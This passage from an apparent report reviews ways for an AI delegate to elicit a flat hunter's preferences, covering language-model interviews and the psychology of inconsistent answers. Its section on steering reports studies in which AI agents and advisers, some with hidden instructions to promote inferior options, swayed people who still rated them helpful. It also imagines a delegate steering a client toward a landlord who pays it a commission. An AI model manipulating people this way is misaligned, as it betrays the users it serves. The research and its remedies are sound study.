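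In the television game, relaxing the price limit during the search is a mistake, because the buyer can return to an earlier store and the best limit never changes. The mistake wasn't very expensive. Programs that computer science students wrote to play the game paid about 830 on average, including search costs, compared with about 790 for the optimal rule. The flat hunter, who has a deadline and can't go back, is right to lower their minimum standard and only has to decide how fast.

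So the delegate should ask for more than one minimum standard. "What would you take this week?" and "What would you take if you had found nothing by the 20th?" are both easy questions, and the second allows for the fact that she would probably lower her standard over time anyway. If she says "After five viewings, just take the best one," the delegate has to tell her that someone else will have taken that home by then, and ask what it should accept from the sixth viewing onward.

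## Running the interview with a language model

Swing scores, coin tosses and bisection all need questions with a fixed form, but few people describe the home they want that way. The flat hunter is more likely to say, "I'd like to pay about $1,500 and be within 45 minutes of work, somewhere quiet-ish, but I'm flexible for the right place." A language model can hold that kind of conversation, but it then has to turn her answer into something precise enough to decide whether she should sign for flat B.

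### From a conversation to a decision

The simplest record is the transcript. The model rereads it whenever an offer comes in and judges whether she would take the flat. The transcript keeps her exact words, such as "quiet-ish" and "for the right place", along with any reasons she gave. But the model interprets those words anew each time, so it may accept one flat and refuse a nearly identical one a week later, and she can't check in advance what it will do.

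Rules are easier to check. "At most $1,500 and at most 45 minutes" takes her a few seconds to approve, but it loses her flexibility and, as before, lets through only C. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* uses a kind of rule that keeps one trade-off. An option may break a condition by a limited amount if it makes up for this elsewhere:

commute ≤ 45 min and (rent ≤ $1,500, or rent ≤ $1,700 with commute ≤ 15 min)

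Now B passes too. Every further trade-off needs its own clause, though, and the delegate has to discover it first.

A fitted utility scores every combination of rent and commute. With equal weights and a minimum utility of 0.5, it accepts all three flats, including A, which is five minutes over her commute limit but $300 cheaper than the rent she named. It leaves out her reasons, and also "quiet-ish" unless the delegate makes quiet an attribute. A weight of 0.5 also looks the same whether she stated it or the model guessed it from her tone.

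A delegate can reasonably keep all three: the utility to score flats, the rules for limits that nothing can offset, and the transcript to consult when the score looks odd. None of them covers a topic that never came up in the interview. That gap matters most when the delegate cannot ask the person again, as in Anthropic's Project Deal.

### Letting the model choose its questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model write its own questions and then predict the person's decisions from the answers. They call this Generative Active Task Elicitation, or GATE. The model, GPT-4, reads the conversation so far and writes whatever question it expects to be most informative. Unlike the adaptive methods that calculate the value of information, it relies on its own judgement. Li and colleagues tested three types of question, which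 for the flat hunter might look like this:

| Type of question | Example | Strength and weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented case | "Would you take a fifth-floor flat with no lift at $1,300?" | Concrete, and may raise something she hadn't considered, but covers one case at a time |
| Yes-or-no question | "Do you mind stairs?" | More general and still easy to answer, but brings out little detail |
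| Open-ended question | "What made you want to leave your last flat?" | Can bring out anything, but may be too broad or too hard |

In early trials they also let people chat freely with the model. The model repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the latest answer and lost track of the task, so they restricted each interview to one type of question.

The 388 participants each spent five minutes on one method in one of three tasks. They then judged a set of test cases: whether they would read each of 16 articles, whether it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in each of 28 situations, or whether each of 54 strings looked like a valid email address. GPT-4 read the record of the five minutes and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each case. If it gave 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues then measured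 how much this score improved on the score without any interview and added up the improvement over the five minutes, so a method that raised the score early beat one that reached the same score late.

The researchers compared GATE with a paragraph that people wrote about their own preferences. In the article task, they also compared it with examples that people labelled by saying yes or no to real news articles. The researchers picked them either at random or to cover 15 clusters of similar articles.

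Open-ended questions beat every alternative for articles and emails, and did about as well as written paragraphs on the stolen bread question. People found answering questions no more tiring than writing a paragraph, and often less tiring. The email result is weaker than it sounds, because the model did slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information at all. One person, for example, wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People also overestimated the paragraphs they wrote. In the article task, they rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but at only 3.9 after seeing the test cases.

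Much of GATE's advantage was speed. At the end of the five minutes it was still generally ahead, but often not by a statistically significant margin. Li and colleagues conclude that GATE learns quickly and then levels off, after which further questions may not be worth asking.

In their pilot experiments, GPT-4 tended to give the same answer for the whole test set when they asked it for a plain yes or no instead of a probability. They suspect its internal threshold was badly placed. This matters a good deal for a delegate that has to accept or refuse. In this report's terms, the model may have learned something about the person's utility and still had no usable bar. They also tried a score that depends only on whether the model gives higher probabilities to the cases a person accepts than to those the person rejects. The gains were smaller and noisier by that score. Some of the original gain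 may therefore have come from learning how often a person says yes, which is useful for setting a bar but doesn't help to rank two flats.

The transcripts also contain examples of models losing information. Mixtral, a smaller model, was still asking about post-apocalyptic fiction more than ten turns after a person said they loved it. When the person asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about running and emergency preparedness. A delegate that kept returning to noise in this way would never find out about the dog. Another person said that an address didn't need a full stop after the @ sign, but later accepted an ordinary address that had one. GPT-4 correctly predicted that the person would accept it, but its successor, GPT-4o, predicted from the earlier answer that they would reject it.

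### Calculating the questions or training the questioner

Later systems try to choose better questions than a language model would on its own. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents one called OPEN. The language model lists features that might matter and puts the questions into plain words, while a Bayesian model keeps probabilities for the features' weights and picks the comparison that should reveal most about them. In tests with people, OPEN did better than methods that used only a language model or only the Bayesian calculation. But a feature missing from the list never gets a weight, however often the person brings it up.

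*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to ask useful questions. The model interviews another model that plays a person with a hidden background, and the training favours questions that make a good final response more likely. After two rounds of training, the trained model's responses beat the original's on 72% of tasks. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) trains a questioner for household tasks. A teacher model is given the user's preferences, and a student model learns to copy the teacher's actions and to ask a question when it lacks the information to predict them. The trained student satisfied new users' preferences 6.1% better than an untrained model that reasoned step by step. In both studies a model played the users, so neither questioner was trained by interviewing real people.

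### When she can't answer yet

Asking the flat hunter whether she minds a prepayment electricity meter is useless if she has never heard of one. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, object that AI agents usually treat the user as an expert who already has every preference. Their alternative user model, CoPref, borrows a distinction from economics. People can state a preference about a *search feature*, such as rent, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before they have a view on an *experience feature*, such as the feel of a street, and they need an explanation before they have a view on a *credence feature*, such as the meter. A simulated CoPref user starts with few preferences and gains a new one only when the agent brings up the feature in a suitable way.

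Saracay and colleagues checked this picture with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater and considered ten of its features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. The researchers counted anything a participant wrote as a preference, so some of these may be answers people gave only because they were asked again. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so the delegate can't decide in advance which features of a flat to explain and which to just ask about.

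In their benchmark, CoShop, agents shop for 300 CoPref users, 100 each for fashion, films and books. Each user is based on a real person's record, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one, using only the preferences she has gained by then, and the pair succeeds if she picks the target.

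The highest score was 56%, by GPT-5.2 in fashion. GPT-4.1 mini, a much smaller model, had the best scores for films (46%) and books (20%). The models could search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all of the user's preferences at the start, compared with 27.6% after a conversation. The five models are older than the best ones now available, so the gap between those two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

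All five models asked plenty of questions but hardly ever explained a technical feature. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something the user had already said clearly, and it stopped after two turns in 37% of conversations. The models also showed example items but described them incompletely, often repeating features the user already knew about. When Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's score for films rose from 46% to 63%. Access to the user's past ratings didn't help.

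The flat hunter's delegate can easily copy the successful change. When it describes an example flat, it can mention the meter, the notice period and the bar downstairs without waiting for her to ask. It has more reason to do so than the agents in CoShop, because she won't be there to make the final choice. CoShop's users choose for themselves, and with full preferences and full descriptions, their choices were better than every agent's own first recommendation.

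CoPref leaves out the risk that an agent's slanted explanations will change what the user prefers. Its user has a fixed target and prefers whatever the target has on each feature, so an explanation can reveal her preferences but can't change them. Although the paper discusses constructing preferences, CoShop is a test of discovery in Plott's sense. It would not penalize an agent that talked every user into disliking prepayment meters.

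### Asking or showing

The ReSHAPE study compares two ways for an agent to use a short conversation with a user, which are asking about preferences and showing complete plans to see how the user reacts. Its simulated travellers begin with a request stricter than what they would accept. For example, one might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but gladly take a 3.3 if meals cost less than $30. The agent can collect up to ten answers or reactions in total. It then rewrites the request, and a separate planner looks for a trip that fits the new version.

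ReSHAPE tested 14 agent systems on 88 trips. The table compares three fixed requests with the system that accepted most of the acceptable plans. In the first two columns, plans far from the traveller's minimum standard count for more than plans near it.

| Request given to the planner | Share of acceptable plans it lets in | Share of the plans it lets in that are acceptable | Trips where the planner found an acceptable plan |
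| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original request | 0.8% | 12.5% | 12% |
| Rewritten by the agent | 31.6% | 25.9% | 44% |
| Original plus one correct trade-off | 53.8% | 26.5% | 55% |
| No conditions at all | 100% | 0.5% | 8% |

One correct trade-off helped more than anything the agents learned. Dropping every condition made the results worse, because nearly all the plans the planner then chose from were unacceptable.

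The agents spent most of their effort asking questions, but showing plans worked better when the model and the amount of feedback were the same. Showing plans raised the combined score for the first two columns by 9.7 points on a 0-to-100 scale with Gemini 3.6 Flash (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 15.0) and by 11.2 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These gains are large, given that the request with the correct trade-off scored only 21.5.

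The flats help to explain why. If the delegate asks, "Would you go above $1,500?", she will probably say, "Maybe, for the right place." If it describes flat B instead, at $1,700 and 15 minutes from work, she can say that she would take it. Suppose she also says that she would refuse A. With w as her rent weight and b as her bar,

0.9 − 0.6w ≥ b > 0.2 + 0.6w

so w must be below 0.583, and b must lie between the utilities of the two flats. She has given information about her weights and her bar together, without naming a number.

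To check the simulated travellers, 20 people each judged six cases on behalf of a traveller described to them. Most participants agreed with the simulation in 11 of 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other. Individual choices matched the simulation 76% of the time. This is good evidence that the simulation applies a description much as people would. But the participants weren't choosing their own holidays, so it doesn't show that people discover their own trade-offs in this way, or that their minimum standard stays the same while they search. A simulated traveller's standard can't change, but a real person who sees three splendid flats may well refuse a fourth that she would otherwise have taken.

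Li and colleagues tested simulated users more directly. They repeated their interviews with a model playing the participants and checked whether the same methods performed best. They generally did for articles and emails, but not for the stolen bread. A simulated user is probably reliable enough for comparing methods on rent and commute, but may not be for the choice between quiet and company, which is partly about how she wants to live.

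### When the interviewer supplies the answer

An agent that explains features and picks examples has many chances to influence the person's answers. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured how strong such influence can be among experts. They asked 50 analysts who specialise in cause and effect to evaluate a farm advice programme with the help of an AI coding agent, and to recommend whether to expand it. The analysts had to make four choices of method, each with two defensible options. Such choices depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out.

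For each choice, a coin toss, unknown to the analysts, decided which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, the agent had instructions not to misrepresent the data and to change its position if the evidence went against it.

The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant no influence. The rate was similar for all four choices. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian report, gives a range from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for how to measure productivity. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for anything switched 60% of the time if the agent then disagreed with them, and 6% of the time if it agreed.

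They seemed to notice little of this. In their written justifications, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, though according to Obozrevatel the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others.

The final recommendation depended less on what the agent said about it. In Mediafax, 54% of recommendations favoured expansion when the agent favoured it and 36% when it did not, and the main analysis couldn't rule out chance (p = 0.069). By then the analysts had their results and something like a bar, a set threshold for how much the programme had to raise productivity. But the bar protected them less than it seems, because the agent had already influenced the methods that produced the number they compared with it. In an exploratory analysis,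 the coin tosses for the methods alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A flat hunter who sets a firm bar of 0.55 has the same problem if the interviewer influences her weights.

TecnoAndroid's Italian article *Studio Anthropic* objects that people can follow a convincing and sound argument without giving up their independence. That is fair to each analyst, but an equally sound argument for the other side was available each time, and a coin flip decided which one the analyst heard. The better objection is that the effect may usually be smaller, because the researchers made the agents' leanings stronger than usual so that they could measure it. They also tested only one task and one model. The analysts were choosing methods for a fictional programme, and people may hold more firmly to their own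 tastes in homes. But the flat hunter may not yet know whether they prefer a quiet street or a lively one, much as an expert often forms a view only during the work.

Li and colleagues had looked for a similar influence in GATE and found none. People who had answered the model's questions judged the test cases much like people who had only written a paragraph. This may be partly because GATE's model asked questions and recommended nothing. The test was also coarse, because it compared the share of each group that said yes to a case. If the interview had pushed equal numbers of people toward yes and toward no, the shares would have stayed the same.

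### Helping without steering

The delegate may change the flat hunter's mind by telling her that the bar below flat E is open until 3 a.m., or that most clients regret living above a bar. Whether it has helped her form a preference or steered her depends on what would have happened if it had favoured the other flat. It has helped her if it would still have told her about the bar's hours and she would have ended up with the same preference, but it has steered her if her preference would have flipped along with the delegate's. By this standard, the analysts' agents steered them, although every argument was honest.

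The delegate can also steer her with true facts if it picks them for their effect. The description of E should include the licence, but it should also include the late bakery and the well-lit walk home. Examples can steer her too. If all the quiet flats the delegate shows her are handsome and all the lively ones are shabby, she will learn to like quiet.

Asking the person whether the conversation helped won't reveal whether the model steered them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer that option five- to eightfold, yet between 76% and 87% of participants called them helpful.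 People could similarly give excellent reviews to a delegate that steers them toward a landlord who pays it a commission.

Mediafax lists three remedies from the analysts' trial, which are presenting the arguments for both options, asking for the person's view before recommending anything, and agreeing beforehand which decisions stay with the person. To present both sides, the flat hunter's delegate can describe D and E at equal length, include the best and worst of each, and toss a coin to decide which comes first. To agree on which decisions stay with her, it can ask at the start which conflicts she wants to settle herself.

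The delegate should ask for her view first, mainly to have a record of what changed. Asking first is only weak protection against influence, since the analysts who had stated a view still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Suppose she first gives quiet a weight of 0.4, then raises it to 0.6 after the delegate tells her about a tenant who couldn't sleep. With the earlier figures for the two flats, that changes her preference from E to D. The delegate should keep both numbers, note what it said in between, and ask her what changed her mind. If she says she had forgotten how badly she slept in her last flat, she has her own reason for the new weight. If she can only repeat the story about the tenant, the delegate should tell her an equally vivid story about a lonely winter in a cul-de-sac and see whether she lowers the weight again.

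## How answers about preferences go wrong

The flat hunter can give answers that lead to a bad lease even if the interviewer never steers her. Some mistakes show up during the interview, when two answers that should agree don't, or an answer stays the same even though the question has changed. Others show up only when she has to act, or after she has moved in.

### Choosing and pricing

A delegate might ask a person which of two flats she prefers, or ask what each is worth to her and compare the figures. The two methods should produce the same ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets that had nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing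 $2.

In their largest experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair, did other work for about an hour, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, a pattern called preference reversal. If carelessness were the cause, students should have chosen the long shot and priced the safe bet higher about as often. But only 3% of responses fit that description, while 43% fit the predicted pattern. The students had also felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others.

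Lichtenstein and Slovic think people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough for the poor odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money and had two chances to reconsider each answer. Six still reversed at every opportunity, pricing the bet they had rejected above the one they had chosen, and five did so sometimes.

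The researchers then tried to persuade these eleven students to change their inconsistent answers. In one transcript, Lichtenstein and Slovic question a student who chose the safe bet three times, but whose final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. A trader who owned both bets could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. The trader would then own both bets again and have 150 of his points. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about this money pump. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings.

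The students' remarks suggest what to look for in a transcript. Some mentioned only the odds when they explained a choice, and only the amount they could win when they explained a price. One said that his view of the long shot changed when he had nothing to compare it with. The flat hunter might similarly explain a choice by the commute and a price by the roof terrace.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected preference reversals to disappear under stricter conditions. In their 1979 experiments, people who had chosen the safe bet still put a higher price on the risky one 56% of the time when the bets were imaginary and 70% of the time when they were real.

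*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) is the best later test, and it also suggests a remedy. The researchers offered 184 people two bets, a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. Participants chose between the bets eight times and valued each one directly on a slider. They also chose repeatedly between each bet and various sure amounts, in a mixed order, and the researchers inferred the bet's value from the point at which each person switched between the bet and the sure amount.

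| How the researchers got the values | People who reversed in the usual direction | People who reversed in the other direction | Average value of the long shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slider | 117 | 1 | £18.32 |
| Repeated choices | 12 | 1 | £6.55 |

With the slider, 85 people valued the long shot at more than £12 yet always chose the other bet, which could pay at most £12. A delegate has to choose on a person's behalf, so values that agree with her choices are more useful to it, though Loomes and Pogrebna don't claim that choices reveal the true preference and prices distort it.

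Asking for a price twice doesn't expose the problem. The slider values for two similar long shots had a rank correlation of 0.92, but the slider value and the inferred value for the same long shot had a correlation of only 0.17. A consistent answer in one format may therefore be a poor predictor of the answer in another.

Asking yes-or-no questions instead of asking for a price isn't always enough either. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) found each value by bisection, much as the delegate found the flat hunter's rent limit. Of their 175 participants, 47.5% still reversed their preferences. Unlike Loomes and Pogrebna's procedure, bisection keeps returning to the same option with a new price, which may feel much like naming a price. The delegate can mix its questions about a 40-minute commute with questions about other flats, so that the flat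 hunter treats each as a fresh choice.

Shi and colleagues also let participants avoid a decision by having a computer pick at random for free, or pay a small fee to pick an option themselves. Almost two-thirds chose the computer at least twice in the same task. The range of sure amounts over which they let the computer pick averaged 8% of the expected payoff for the safe bet and 24% for the long shot. A delegate can ask for such a range too: "Between which rents would you be happy for me to toss a coin?" If the range is wide, the delegate shouldn't rely on the exact figure. These ranges don't explain reversals, though, since many people whose ranges for the two bets didn't overlap still made different choices on different occasions.

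### Asking for odds or for amounts

Answers to questions about gambles can also contradict each other. Suppose the flat hunter has said that a fixed rent of $1,600 is as good as a coin toss between $1,000 and $2,000. If the delegate later uses the standard gamble question to ask what odds would make a ticket for the same two rents as good as a fixed $1,600, she should answer 0.5. This holds even if she distorts probabilities, because both questions describe the same toss.

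In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) ran this test in four experiments, in both orders, and found serious inconsistencies in all of them. Random errors can bias a utility curve, but not in the pattern they observed. They attribute the pattern to people treating a sure amount as theirs once they see it next to a gamble. The flat hunter would then see the ticket as a chance to gain $600 or lose $400. If losses matter more to her than gains, she will want a chance of winning above 0.5, perhaps 0.6. The delegate would read that answer as a utility of 0.6 for the same rent that had a utility of 0.5 before.

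People seem to treat whichever option stays the same from one question to the next as their reference point. Sprenger (2010) tested this in *An Endowment Effect for Risk* with 136 students, using wording that never mentioned owning or trading anything. Half compared a fixed gamble with a series of changing sure amounts and were close to neutral about risk. The others compared a fixed sure amount with gambles whose odds changed and were three to four times as likely to avoid risk.

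The way the delegate asks can affect the bar, because holding out for a better flat is a gamble and today's flat is the sure thing. If the delegate keeps today's flat fixed and varies the prospects, she will probably sound cautious and set a low bar. She may set a higher one if the delegate describes the market once and then varies the flat. If she says "I'd hate to lose that one" about an imaginary flat, the delegate should ask again, this time keeping the market fixed and varying the flat.

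McCord and de Neufville's *Lottery Equivalents* (1986) proposes a different remedy, comparing gambles only with other gambles so that neither option is certain. This removes the special appeal of certainty, but perhaps not the effect of keeping one option fixed. When Sprenger compared gambles with gambles, students were still generally more cautious in one direction than in the other.

The unit people answer in also affects the result, and neither money nor odds is neutral. When Shi and colleagues had people value bets by equivalent odds instead of money, the usual reversal fell from about 43% of participants to 9%, while the opposite reversal rose from 5% to 20%. Collins and James (2015) also found fewer reversals with answers in odds, and could explain the remaining ones by randomness in people's choices.

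### Answers that should change but don't

If she would pay $130 a month to save ten minutes, she should pay a good deal more to save thirty. But people sometimes give much the same figure for very different amounts of a benefit, which economists call scope insensitivity. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

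The survey had also told people that these numbers were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so all three may have seemed small. Richard Carson's 1997 review listed more than thirty survey studies in which people paid more for a larger quantity. Complete insensitivity to quantity therefore seems to be the exception, though paying only slightly more for a hundred times as much would also pass many of these tests.

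In a transcript, the sign of this problem is that the person gives the same round figure whatever the quantity, such as "I'd pay another hundred for that." Showing both quantities together often helps. The psychologist Christopher Hsee asked students to price two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries in perfect condition and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered $24 for the smaller one or $20 for the larger one. Students who saw both offered $19 for the smaller one and $27 for the larger one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary. The delegate should therefore ask about two quantities together, such as ten minutes and thirty minutes.

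Weights can be just as unresponsive. An attribute's weight has to change when the range of its scale does, but Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjust their weights much less than they should. Suppose the delegate narrows the rent scale to $1,000 to $1,500 and leaves the commute scale alone. The flat hunter's rent weight should then fall from 0.6 to 0.43. If she repeats "60–40" because that is how she thinks of herself, the delegate will value a minute of commuting at less than $7 a month instead of $13.

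In 1995, Gregory Fischer compared three ways of asking people for weights. The weights depended most on each attribute's range when people made explicit trade-offs, less when they scored swings, and least when they rated importance. This supports asking for explicit trade-offs, such as dollars per minute. It also means that swing scores need checking, even though the swing question mentions the endpoints of the range.

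Weights also depend on how finely the interviewer divides the subject. Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt showed in 1988 that an attribute gets more weight in total when people weight its parts separately. One likely cause is that people start by giving every item an equal share and don't adjust enough. If the delegate replaces "commute" with "time on the train" and "walk to the station", equal shares would be a third each. If the flat hunter's answers then fall a third of the way from her real weights to equal ones, her rent weight drops from 0.6 to 0.51, and B replaces A as her best flat.

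An AI interviewer can easily cause this by accident. If it asks about noise from the street, the neighbours and the plumbing but asks only one question about rent, its notes will make noise look very important, more because of the questions it chose than because of anything she said. Sarah Jacobi and Benjamin Hobbs (2007) modelled the pull towards equal weights and used the model to correct people's answers. In an interview, it is simpler to ask for the weight of the whole commute first, divide that among its parts, and then ask whether a minute on the train still has the price she gave earlier.

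### What people say and what they do

The delegate could find all the errors described so far by asking again. But if the person says in the interview that she would pay $1,350 when she would really pay only $1,200, her answers may all agree, so asking again may not reveal the error.

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the offer is real. Estimates of its size vary a lot. In a 2005 meta-analysis of 28 studies, James Murphy and colleagues found that hypothetical values averaged 2.6 times the real ones, but a few very large gaps raised that average, and the median ratio was only 1.35. Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt (2020) combined 77 studies of ordinary consumer goods and estimated the bias at 21%. They also found that asking people directly for a price overstated real payments by less than indirect methods, which infer the price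 from choices between products.

That last finding is in tension with the evidence from preference reversals, where values inferred from choices did better. But the two literatures measure accuracy differently. Loomes and Pogrebna compared prices with choices between the same bets, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt compared hypothetical payments with real ones. A delegate can reasonably infer her weights from her choices and still ask her directly for a limit.

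It shouldn't just cut her rent limit by 21%, because most of the research concerns things people can do without, and she has to live somewhere. She may also refuse too easily in an interview, where turning down a dark flat doesn't mean spending another week in a hotel. Her stated minimum standard could therefore be too strict or too lenient.

A quick yes with no mention of what she would give up is a reason to ask more, because people tend to accept hypothetical offers more readily than real ones. Karen Blumenschein and colleagues tested two remedies for this hypothetical bias in a field experiment with people who could buy a diabetes management programme. Counting only those who were "definitely sure" they would buy it brought hypothetical purchases into line with real ones, but warning people about the bias beforehand did not. John List had found that such a warning worked for ordinary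 buyers of sports cards but not for experienced dealers. So after she accepts an imaginary flat, the delegate can ask, "Are you definitely sure, or only probably?" and place less trust in a "probably".

People also adjust their answers to look good. Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau asked university graduates about things like failed courses and checked their answers against the university's records. The graduates were more honest in a web questionnaire than with a human interviewer on the phone. A flat hunter may likewise be more willing to tell a machine than a person that she wants an impressive address, though this advantage could disappear if the machine is chatty and praises her answers.

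The wording can reveal such answers. "I suppose one should live near a park" states a standard that may not reflect the client's own preference. The delegate can ask when she last went to a park. The delegate can also make an unflattering answer easier to give by asking, "Some clients care a lot about the address and others don't. Which are you?" That wording is a sensible precaution, but the graduates' study only supports keeping the questionnaire private.

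### Reasons people don't have

The delegate will often ask why she prefers a flat, because a reason applies to more flats than a ranking does. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know why they choose as they do. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by the knit or the feel, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, almost all said no.

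Critics replied that this was a harsh test because a single shopper sees only one arrangement, so she can't observe an effect that the researchers found by comparing many shoppers. She may know that the last pair felt nicest to her without knowing that it would have felt less nice on the left.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to check people's explanations one by one. In their 2005 experiment, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they defended the face they had rejected, and some praised details that the face they had chosen did not have. The researchers called this choice blindness. They later found it in a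 supermarket, where shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and then explained their choice while sampling the one they had rejected. The shoppers noticed at most a third of the swaps.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment with an expert interviewer who helped participants relive the moment of choosing in detail before they explained their choice. Participants then detected 80% of the swaps. The study was small and the interviewing took skill, but it suggests asking her to recall a specific experience, as in "Tell me about the last time you viewed a flat. What did you notice first?" A question like "Why do you like quiet streets?" invites her to theorize about herself. A reason that would suit anyone, such as "good location", is a sign that she is theorizing.

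Asking for reasons can also change the preference. In a 1991 study, Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with trained experts' ranking when students gave no reasons, and 0.11 when they first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. A later study on posters is more relevant, because experts are an odd standard for someone's own taste in jam. Students who had analysed their reasons chose different posters to take home from those who hadn't, and were less satisfied with them three weeks later.

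John McMackin and Paul Slovic replicated the harm from giving reasons in 2000 for judgements of how much people would like advertisements, but found that giving reasons improved estimates of factual quantities. Choosing a flat involves both kinds of judgement. Reasons probably help her work out how much time and money a commute takes, and may get in the way when she judges whether a street feels like home. The delegate should therefore record which street she prefers before it asks why. If she then changes her mind, it shouldn't assume that the second answer is better because it came with an argument.

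### What she will enjoy

She may report her wishes accurately and still be wrong about what living in the flat will be like. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert followed students at an American university that assigned them to houses by lottery. Before moving in, the students expected to be much happier in the popular houses than in the unpopular ones. A year later, students in both kinds of house were about equally happy. When predicting this, they had concentrated on the location and the building, which differed between houses, and paid too little attention to the people they would live with, who mattered more.

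Linda Levine and colleagues objected in 2012 that part of the error in this field comes from the questions researchers ask. People predict how they will feel about an event, but are later asked how they feel in general, when the event may not be on their minds. Wilson and Gilbert disputed this. The objection has less force for the housing study, because a delegate also wants to know how happy the person will be once she has stopped thinking about the flat.

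An interviewer can't see this error, but it can notice when all her predictions are about features she would see at a viewing. It can then ask about an ordinary Tuesday evening: when she would get home, what she would do and whom she would see. The evidence is better for asking someone who has had the experience than for asking this kind of question. In a 2009 study by Gilbert and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a short speed date. One group saw the man's photograph and profile, and another saw only how much one other woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's errors were about half as large, yet most of the women thought the profile would be more useful. For flat E, the delegate could ask the current tenant how they sleep.

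### What practice and money can fix

Many economists regard these results as beginners' mistakes, in line with Plott's discovered preference hypothesis. Some of the strongest support comes from *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996), in which people's bids generally agreed with their choices after five rounds of an auction with feedback.

Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that bids in repeated auctions drifted towards the price in the previous round. People may therefore become consistent in auctions because they learn the market price, which doesn't help a delegate find out what a flat is worth to one person. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, avoided this problem by letting people watch the lotteries being played before they answered. The usual reversal became less common but was still more common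 than the opposite one.

Making the payoffs real helps less on its own. Preference reversals persisted when Lichtenstein and Slovic, and then Grether and Plott, used real payoffs. The students in Sprenger's study also knew that one of their choices would count for real, yet their caution still depended on which option stayed fixed. Payment removes hypothetical bias, because the choice is then real, but it can't do much about mispredicted enjoyment, since the person already has every reason to predict correctly.

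A renter gets little practice at choosing flats, because she may do it only once every few years and never finds out what the flats she refused would have been like. The delegate can give her some practice by going through three of last year's listings and telling her after each answer what it would have done: "Based on what you've told me, I would have signed for this one and stopped looking." If she objects, the delegate has found an error before acting on it. This should work best for errors in her weights and her minimum standard, but it can't show her how she will feel in the flat next winter.

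### A short consistency check

For the remaining errors, the most useful check is to ask about the same trade-off in two ways, far apart in the conversation. Early on, the delegate asks her what rent would make two flats equally good to her. Near the end, it asks her to choose between flats A and B. If the answers disagree, it repeats the first question with minutes in place of rent.

| Question | Her answer | What a minute off the commute is worth to her | Rent weight |
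| --- | --- | --- | --- |
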